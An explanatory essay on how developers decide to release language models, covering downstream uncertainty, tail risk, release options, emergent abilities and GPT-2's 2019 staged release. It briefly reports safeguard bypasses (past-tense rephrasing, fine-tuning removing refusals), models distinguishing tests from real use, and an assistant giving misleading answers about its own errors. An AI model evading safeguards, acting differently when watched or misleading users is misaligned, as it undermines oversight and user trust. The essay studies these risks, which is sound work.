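# Releasing language models without knowing who will use them or how

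## Release decisions and the two things a developer cannot know

A general-purpose language model is trained on a broad range of text, and people can use it for many tasks its developer did not choose. The same model can draft a letter, translate a contract, write computer code and answer a medical question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, defines general-purpose AI by this variety of tasks, in contrast to software specialised for one function or domain. A developer that has finished training such a model must decide whether to release it, to whom and in what form. Since 2019 developers have released models in stages, sold access to them over the internet, limited them to a few vetted organisations and published them for anyone to download.

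Makers of most other products face an easier decision, because they build a product for one purpose and know who will use it and how. A company that sells dose-checking software to hospital pharmacies knows that pharmacists will enter drugs, body weights and ages. It can test the software on those entries and have it reject everything else. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of a toaster, which cannot design a bioweapon but can do little besides make toast. By contrast, no simple or reliable method can stop every owner of a personal computer from using it to violate privacy or infringe copyright without severely limiting what the machine can do. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, called the belief that such a method exists the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Language models pose the same problem. As Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient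 of Generative AI Release*, people can adapt one model to correct grammar and translate, or to write phishing messages and spam.

### Who will use the model, and how

A developer releasing a language model does not know who will use it or how. Both unknowns concern downstream use, which is whatever users, businesses and other developers do with a model after release.

Asking who will use a model means asking how many people will use it and what their skills, intentions and vulnerabilities are. These change together as a model becomes easier to reach. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on money, hardware, skill and a usable interface. A chat window removes most of the skill barrier, so a doctor with no programming experience can work with a model, and so can a would-be attacker who could never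 have set one up alone. People used the early interfaces of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to generate malicious code. Vulnerability is harder for a developer to see than skill, because a lonely teenager and a novelist may type the same sentence.

How people will use a model is uncertain even when the developer knows exactly who they are. One reason is that tasks are open-ended. Another is that users and businesses attach tools, so a model that once only produced text can search the web, run programs or send messages. OpenAI's "dots", the assistants it opened to a wider group of subscribers in December 2026, work across a customer's apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an assistant that notices a price drop on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the owner approves. People also modify models. Fine-tuning is the further training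 of a finished model on new data to change what it does. It can undo a developer's safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and account bans that block or reduce harmful use. According to Solaiman and colleagues, this can happen even with a closed model that the developer lets customers fine-tune, and even when the customer means no harm.

Changes of this kind can make an old test result obsolete. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes an invented case in which a company, after a long period of safe commercial use, raises the number of requests customers can send per hour. Programs that run the model in a loop, which used to get stuck after a few minutes, become practical, and start-ups build products on them. Journalists then discover a political destabilisation campaign run with the same technique. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that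 training produced, have not changed. A developer that tested only the model would have missed the danger, which came from the higher usage limit and other people's software.

Vetting customers therefore solves only part of the problem. It narrows the range of users, but a vetted business may build a product for people the developer has not vetted, and its engineers may find uses that nobody discussed before signing the contract.

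Both unknowns involve two kinds of harm, misuse and harm in well-meant use. Misuse is the use of a model to cause harm on purpose, such as through fraud, malware, or sexual images of people who never consented. Harm in well-meant use is harm that people suffer or cause without intending it, as when a patient follows bad medical advice. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, and they add a category of systemic risks, such as effects on employment, that arise from wide adoption. The two kinds of harm need different remedies, since banning an account may stop a fraudster but makes little sense when the model has misled the user. Intent also doesn't indicate how severe a harm will be. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, a goal that many product teams would share. The models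 became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable versions.

### One in a million among a billion

Suppose that one user in a million does something gravely harmful with a model, or suffers grave harm through it. Among a billion users,

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 people.

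The rate is an illustration, but OpenAI did announce in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

Suppose the developer first tries the model on 1,000 people drawn at random from the same population. The chance of including at least one person from the harmful or harmed group is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1 percent. A trial would need roughly three million people for a 95 percent chance of including one. A satisfaction rate also doesn't measure how severe the harm is. If everyone else finds the model helpful, the rate is 99.9999 percent whether the remaining person in each million received a bad recipe or help with a poison. Harm that is too rare to show up in ordinary testing, but severe or frequent in total at full scale, is called tail risk.

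The same arithmetic applies to queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a request that it refuses in a test may still succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that query *i* produces a given bad behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*ᵢ. If users send *n* queries and get one answer to each, the probability of at least one bad answer is

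1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

which creeps towards certainty as *n* grows, even if every *p*ᵢ is tiny.

Their remedy is to measure these small probabilities and extrapolate. They convert each one into a score, −log(−log *p*), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each is among the test queries, fit a straight line and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate fell within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of the misuse cases. This makes the problem of scale look partly tractable, but the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. A developer cannot use it to forecast the risk from kinds of requests it never thought to collect, so even a good answer to the problem of scale would not tell the developer who will use the model or how.

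### The gradient of release

Solaiman (2023), of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, arranged the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 along a gradient of six release levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through the cloud or an application programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. At several of these levels, a developer can also choose to limit access to particular users, which is called gating. Later that year, Seger and colleagues relied on Solaiman's gradient in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They call the choice between open and closed, which is how public argument often treats release, a false dichotomy.

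Release options can be grouped by who controls the model. Hosted products and APIs keep it on servers the developer controls, while downloadable and fully open systems give other people the weights.

| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Its own staff | All use, but none by outsiders | Everything |
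| Restricted release | Chosen outside users | Their use, if the model stays on its servers | Each user's access, but no copies already handed over |
| Staged release | A group that grows, or a model that grows, step by step | The results of each step before the next | The next step; earlier steps only if it kept the weights |
| Hosted product or API | Anyone who meets the terms | Accounts, requests and answers | Accounts, features or the whole service |
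| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Downloads and public reports, but no private use | Its own distribution, but no existing copies |

Keeping a model internal is the easiest option to reverse and the least informative. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher began this way. Only the developer can study such a system. Solaiman objects that this concentrates power in a few wealthy companies whose staff seldom include the people most affected. Keeping a model internal also forgoes any good it would have done if released.

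Restricted release lets a developer learn from outside use at modest risk, provided that the restriction holds. It holds best when the model stays on the developer's own servers. Once chosen users can download a model, they can pass it to colleagues, and the developer has no sure way to notice. Staged release is a schedule that can include any of the other options. OpenAI used it in 2019 for the language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months. The pauses between stages give researchers time to look for harm, but outsiders can cut them short. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

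People use a hosted product through an application such as a chat window, whereas API access lets other software send requests to the model. In both cases the developer can watch, limit or stop use. O'Brien and colleagues list five corrections a developer can make after release: restrict particular users, limit how often they can query the model, remove or filter features, prohibit certain uses, and shut the model down. Withdrawal can be quick. Meta took down the public demonstration of its science model Galactica within three days, after outsiders pointed to risks such as disinformation.

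This control is weaker in practice than in theory. Attackers steal access keys, monitoring raises privacy objections, and there can be more traffic than reviewers can handle. Customers' dependence on the model is probably the greater obstacle. If a hospital or an emergency service has built a model into its work, suddenly withdrawing it can cause harm, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallback systems with such customers in advance. Correcting a model also doesn't retrieve answers that users have already copied.

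With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can run and alter the model. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which stops some casual users, but Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the copies on private machines or make their owners install a safer version. Hardware still limits who benefits and who can do damage. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost at least $200,000 in early 2025, while a small model derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. A release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow, is a separate question from whether anyone can undo the release.

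Solaiman's gradient is still in use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from it but would have regulators administer the tiers of access, whereas Solaiman leaves decisions about access to the developer.

### Learning from release and preventing harm

A developer learns how people use a model mainly by releasing it, but has the most power to prevent harm before release. By the time it has proof of harm, it has already exposed the public. But it would wait indefinitely if it released nothing until it understood the consequences, because most of those consequences depend on people who do not yet have the model.

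David Collingridge described this problem in 1980 for technology in general: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which quotes the passage, says Collingridge thought the problem could be overcome and favoured controls that adapt to new evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may make ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, or leave the public unprotected if they wait.

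Pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's abilities and behaviour before release, reduces the dilemma but does not remove it. Testers can try thousands of harmful requests and still miss a trivial variation. For example, researchers have bypassed trained refusals by putting a request in the past tense. Some failures appear only when the model interacts with other systems, organisations or determined criminals, and some take months to develop. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour after release than it used to be.

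*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: keep the rules flexible enough to change as knowledge improves, or try to predict the possible futures early. Developers have tried both, using staged, restricted and hosted releases to keep a decision open while evidence comes in, and forecasts, evaluations and simulated deployments to seek evidence beforehand.

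The form of release determines how quickly a developer loses the ability to correct a model. A hosted model gradually becomes harder to change as customers come to depend on it. Open weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them, and the developer cannot see how they are used privately, so it also loses much of the evidence that a correction is needed. Open release benefits outside researchers, who can learn more about the model, but their evidence reveals little about what strangers do with their copies.

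Releases can be compared by asking four questions: what the developer expected, who got access first and whether they resembled later users, which uses were recorded afterwards rather than only feared, and whether the developer could reverse the release after seeing the results without an unacceptable burden on itself or its users. Launch announcements and system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and release decision, record what the developer predicted before anyone knew the outcome.

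## Experiments of 2022 on abilities found only after training

Before releasing a model, a developer has to predict what people will do with it from in-house measurements. One of these, the model's average error in predicting text, is so regular that companies can forecast it before training. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) examined how much that regularity helps with decisions about release. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, concluded that it gives companies good reason to build larger models but little idea of what those models will be able to do.

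"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" describes these models by four features. The first is smooth general scaling, which means that overall performance improves predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. It is the only one of the four that helps developers make predictions. The second is abrupt specific abilities, which are skills at particular tasks that appear suddenly when models reach a certain size. The third is open-ended inputs, which means that users can type anything, so an ability may stay hidden until somebody asks for it. The fourth is open-ended outputs, which means that answers vary and are hard to foresee even when the model and the request are fixed.

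### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a vast body of text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The average over all the tokens in a text is the model's loss on that text, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

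By 2022 researchers had found that loss falls along a power law as models grow. It is roughly *aC*^(−*b*), where *C* is computing power and *a* and *b* are constants that a developer can estimate from small, cheap models. This is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and the measurements stayed close to it over several orders of magnitude. The rule holds only if the developer increases computing power, data and model size together, which Ganguli and colleagues compare to the ingredients in a chemical reaction. A company can then estimate what an improvement will cost, which makes a very expensive training run easier to justify. About a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, developers in several countries announced a burst of models of similar size.

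Single tasks can behave differently from the average because each contributes so little to it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which varies far more from day to day than seasonal averages do. Suppose the answers to three-digit additions make up one token in a million of the test text, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 80 percent. The loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.2, but the average over the whole text drops by only about 0.000004, too little for a developer to notice on the loss curve.

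GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition jumped as the model got larger. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding, where guessing earns 25 percent. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the 280-billion version scored 60 percent. A Google model that writes programs improved only slightly as its size grew a hundredfold, but when its size then doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its attempts that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent.

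These results pose a problem for staged release by model size. Outsiders who tested a small version of GPT-3 would have correctly reported that it could not add, but their report would have been a poor guide to the large version. Addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities could appear in the same way.

### Scoring defendants with a model built for something else

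To show what open-ended inputs can bring out, Ganguli and colleagues chose the task of predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, which they thought nobody should give to a language model. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The data included whether each person reoffended and their risk score from COMPAS, a program that uses 137 features to estimate the chance of a new offence within two years. Race is not one of the features, though some of them may correlate with it. ProPublica had found the scores inaccurate and racially biased.

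Other researchers had turned these records into short written descriptions and asked people with little or no experience of criminal justice to make the same prediction. The Anthropic team gave the descriptions to language models of increasing size, with a few examples of the task in the prompt. They tested prompts with and without the defendant's race. Besides accuracy, they measured the ratio of false positive rates for Black and white defendants. A false positive is a prediction that someone would reoffend when they did not, and a ratio of 1 would mean that both groups faced this error equally often.

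| Predictor | Accuracy | False-positive rate, Black defendants relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

The largest model was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, a specialised product, but when the prompt mentioned race, its errors were more uneven between Black and white defendants. Its false positive rates were still lower than those of COMPAS for both groups, at 30 percent for Black defendants and 12.6 percent for white ones, against 45 and 24 percent. The model's rates give a ratio nearer 2.4 than 2.21, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure. Ganguli and colleagues caution that such datasets contain measurement errors and biases, and that nobody should draw conclusions about real courts from them.

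Nobody had built the model to predict recidivism. The ability came with the general improvement in predicting text, and it would have stayed unknown if the team had not thought to test for it. Accuracy rose smoothly with model size, and from about 12 billion parameters so did the racial disparity. A developer could have plotted both curves in advance, but only if it had already thought of recidivism. The experiment is evidence of a possible downstream use, not a recorded one, but there was a real precedent in AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3 whose players could steer it to any subject.

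Because the model's outputs were open-ended, even a plain request could cause problems. The team asked an assistant built on the 52-billion-parameter model to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems, got several details wrong, and gave misleading answers when they asked whether it was sure. In a separate measurement, the rudeness and disrespect in generated text increased smoothly with model size. A model that predicts human text better also predicts its unpleasant parts better, so a lower loss doesn't imply less harm.

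### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named and defined the sudden jumps in ability. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that the jumps may be a mirage created by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, scores such as accuracy and exact match give no credit for a near miss, so they jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates the effect with the curve *x*^*n*, which stays close to zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. Addition fits this curve well, because a model that gets each digit of a four-digit sum right with probability *x*, independently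 of the others, gets the whole sum right with probability *x*^4. Working backwards from GPT-3's results gives the following.

| GPT-3 version | Whole sums right | Single digits right, if *x*^4 holds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | under 1% | under 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The last column is a calculation and not a measurement, but the sudden leap has become fairly steady progress.

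Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), reply that a metric can be smooth because it measures the wrong thing. One smooth metric in the dispute is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose two models ignore the question. One always assigns all its probability to option A, and the other gives each of four options 25 percent. If the correct answers are spread evenly, the first scores 1.5 and the second 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, even though neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

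Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss instead of size, calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss lack it. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". The same review reports that Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed abilities to memory, linguistic knowledge and the model's use of examples in the prompt. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), defends emergence, citing tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. On this evidence, the objection about metrics explains some of the well-known jumps, probably including addition, but not all of them.

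The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for release decisions. Nobody would use a calculator that got 53 percent of its digits right, and a program that attacks a computer has to run. Someone who knew the underlying smooth curve could in principle predict when a model would become useful for such a purpose, but this has proved hard in practice. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024), who regard predictable scaling as crucial to deployment decisions, went on to study why scores on multiple-choice tests remain hard to predict. They are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, and those probabilities fluctuate as computing power grows.

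Forecasts are more accurate when the developer names the task beforehand. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses small models to predict the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The average error was 4 percentage points, and under 2 points on four of the tests. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Neubig (2026) found that four families of models acquired simple skills in much the same order during training, and usually acquired composite skills after their components. This structure made it possible to predict progress on some simple composite tasks without testing the models on them, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

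Such methods could have forecast the recidivism result, which rose gradually and was not emergent in the disputed sense. But however the argument about metrics is settled, someone would first have had to put crime prediction, or something close to it, on the list of tasks.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of its models' loss, hoping that developers would use the measure to set shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding overall progress in AI. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. These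 losses correspond to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct next token with GPT-3.5 and 40 percent with GPT-4.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and one year at the later pace.

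This acceleration does not contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to resources for a given way of training. METR's lines track progress over time, which also depends on how much a company spends and how quickly its methods improve. But anyone outside OpenAI who had extended the 2022 trend to 2025 would have been badly wrong, so even what the 2022 argument treated as predictable is predictable mainly to the developer. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, relays Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The blogger doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

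Loss also leaves out everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own falling curve in December and expressed the same reservation, while calling loss an excellent research tool. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training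 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the omission of later training among four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes in a post. Another is that loss is far from any test a developer could act on.

A later result in mathematics closely resembles the addition result, at a much higher level. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), reports that OpenAI had been trying its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. When loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the staff's chat threads. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Huxiu reports that if the trend continues, the next transformative abilities may appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody knows what they will be, and existing tests may not cover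 them.

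## GPT-2 in 2019: a model released in four stages

In 2019 OpenAI had to decide on the release of its new language model, GPT-2, without knowing what other people could use it for. It watched how people used each size of the model before deciding whether to publish the next. The company recorded its reasons in detail. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews, adds accounts from OpenAI's staff, critics and imitators.

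### The February announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a few lines typed by a user in the same style for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts produced reasonable text. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

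In its announcement, OpenAI named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing messages. It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate. It also expected good uses, including writing assistants, better chatbots and translation.

Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It published only the smallest version, with a paper and the code for generating text. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

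Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in February that this was the first of four stages. The company promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did not introduce the term "staged release" until May. Much of the early criticism was therefore a response to what looked like a refusal to publish.

A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane gives the pseudonym Cameron, recalled that staff had worried about "deep fakes for text" during 2018. Some people advised against releasing the model before the American midterm elections that November. A few weeks later, Cameron was generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport and was startled by how good it had become. OpenAI also had two motives that had less to do with GPT-2's own dangers. Google researchers had just published a related design and listed long, realistic articles among its exciting applications, so OpenAI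 wanted to frame the subject before others did. Its staff also wanted to set a precedent for caution because they expected later models to need it more. The release was partly practice for those models, so if GPT-2 did little harm, that would not by itself show that the caution was pointless.

### The four releases and the reasons for them

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model | Main reasons it gave |
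|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text | Larger versions might produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector | Much less risk than the full model, and many others could train something similar |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template contract for sharing models | Early partner research, and similar caution at other laboratories |
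| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report | Little gain in credibility over the August model, and no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI gave its fullest list of release considerations in May. The list covered how easily various users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, and OpenAI's estimate of when others would replicate the model. It also included evidence of real use, experts' guesses about uses nobody could observe, demonstrations of possible misuse, demand for good uses, and the opinions of people likely to be affected. OpenAI did not rank these factors or set a level of misuse that would stop the next release, and it remained uncertain about some of them.

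By August, readers had found GPT-2's text convincing and detectors had proved unreliable. OpenAI said this made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, but it still released the 774-million-parameter version. It planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's finding or malicious use of the new version changed its mind.

OpenAI released the last of the four versions of GPT-2 in November 2019. Other organisations had already released larger models, but OpenAI wanted to give developers an example of a completed staged release. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

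OpenAI could have cancelled a later stage, but it could not undo an earlier one, because each stage put weights on the internet. The licence allowed almost any use and asked people to use GPT-2 "responsibly". Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce that request. Evidence from earlier stages was meant to inform later releases, but when OpenAI published the full model, the public had used only smaller versions, the largest of them for about eleven weeks. Experience with a smaller version can mislead because abilities can improve suddenly with size, as GPT-3's ability at addition did.

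The good uses were easier to forecast. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the technical report that accompanied the last two stages, listed writing aids and chatbots among the early applications, much as OpenAI had expected. It also listed some that the February announcement had not named, such as a code-completion program and a text adventure game.

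### Three tiers of malicious actor

Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources.

The lowest tier consists of people with few skills and little money, who may have an ideological motive or just be curious. The report's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that replied to people on Twitter and learned from them. Trolls taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Anyone could give GPT-2 a malicious prompt, though it did not learn from its users as Tay did.

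People in the middle tier can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a fake news generator or a spambot. Hobbyists had already written software that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, where some malicious groups organise. Solaiman and colleagues thought turning such software into a working operation would be slow, and saw minimal immediate risk.

The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a state.

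To look for misuse, OpenAI consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence, and monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It treated public discussion as an early sign of private development. On the forums it found people discussing misuse, including a few who announced explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Those who discussed misuse understood little about machine learning, and there was less discussion by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of OpenAI's February announcement, which had warned of misuse.

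Public discussion is a poor guide to the top tier, because state-backed groups have their own programmers and private channels and no reason to ask for help on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues considered these groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but even experts struggle to observe them. OpenAI could not spare significant resources to monitor them and left that work to governments and specialist companies. The report mentions that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it does not name them or describe what they did.

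The boundaries between tiers could also shift. In 2019, it took skill and supervision to get convincing messages from GPT-2 reliably. Solaiman and colleagues expected that someone would eventually offer a public service for producing text in bulk, and that unskilled people could misuse it as they had misused simple apps for face-swapped videos. They called this a substantial threat but could not predict when it would arrive.

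### Research on credibility, propaganda and detection

By monitoring forums, OpenAI learned something about people's intentions but little about how much GPT-2 could help them. To study that, it shared larger versions with research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, in effect a small restricted release alongside the public one. The template contract barred partners from selling the model or passing it on. It also required them to report every four weeks and to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

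Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their first study, a person picked the most readable of the model's continuations of a *New York Times* article, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *Times* articles.

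Their second study removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

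| Model | Mean credibility, out of 10 | Equivalent mean rating, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | 2.7 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 | 3.0 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes an even rescaling. The smallest of the three models did significantly worse than the other two, which did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI said this small final gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

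The result supports that conclusion only weakly. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers. Nineteen people gave the full model's stories top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. A propagandist who generates many drafts and keeps the best would care more about those stories than about the average. The full model also scored only 0.19 points above the version released in August, but 0.84 above the one released in May. A developer that compares each stage only with the previous one can therefore release a series of small improvements without considering the total increase.

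Readers tended to explain away mistakes if a story seemed plausible, though one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that the author might not be human.

Three Middlebury researchers who study terrorism and extremism tested whether fine-tuning could turn GPT-2 into a source of propaganda. They collected writings and speeches from four ideologies: white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each collection, then gave all four copies the same opening words about the greatest danger facing the world. Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and a program that grouped the outputs by topic separated them mostly by ideology. The outputs did not always match the intended ideology. For example, the white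 supremacist copy once produced several sentences attacking Christianity, apparently because one of its sources had summarised its opponents' arguments before rejecting them.

OpenAI concluded that extremist groups could use GPT-2 in this way. The experiment shows that anyone with modest skill and a collection of texts could have used the technique, but not that any group had done so. The researchers measured word choice and topic rather than influence on readers, so their results do not show whether the generated text would have persuaded anyone.

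Detection was supposed to be the main defence, but it fell short. OpenAI's first detector, a simple statistical one, scored 88 percent on text from the smallest model and 74 percent on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50. Its November detector, a fine-tuned language model, reached about 95 percent on text from the full GPT-2. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy.

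The difference is large in practice. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and a detector has the same error rate on both kinds.

| Accuracy | Machine-written posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 9% |

The 95 percent figure was also a best case. A detector trained on text GPT-2 produced with one method of choosing words could do no better than chance on text produced with another. Short texts were harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90 percent only at about 70 words, longer than many social media posts. Fine-tuning also made detection harder. In the Middlebury team's test, the detector released with Grover, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, missed most of the team's synthetic propaganda.

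Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that Grover's detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. If it flagged even one or two percent of an account's posts, an investigator would have reason to suspect a language model. Such a tool can help expose a campaign, but it cannot screen individual posts. They therefore put more weight on metadata that websites had and OpenAI lacked, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

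### The copies

Withholding a model gains time only until someone else publishes an equivalent. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two student projects show how differently such groups could behave.

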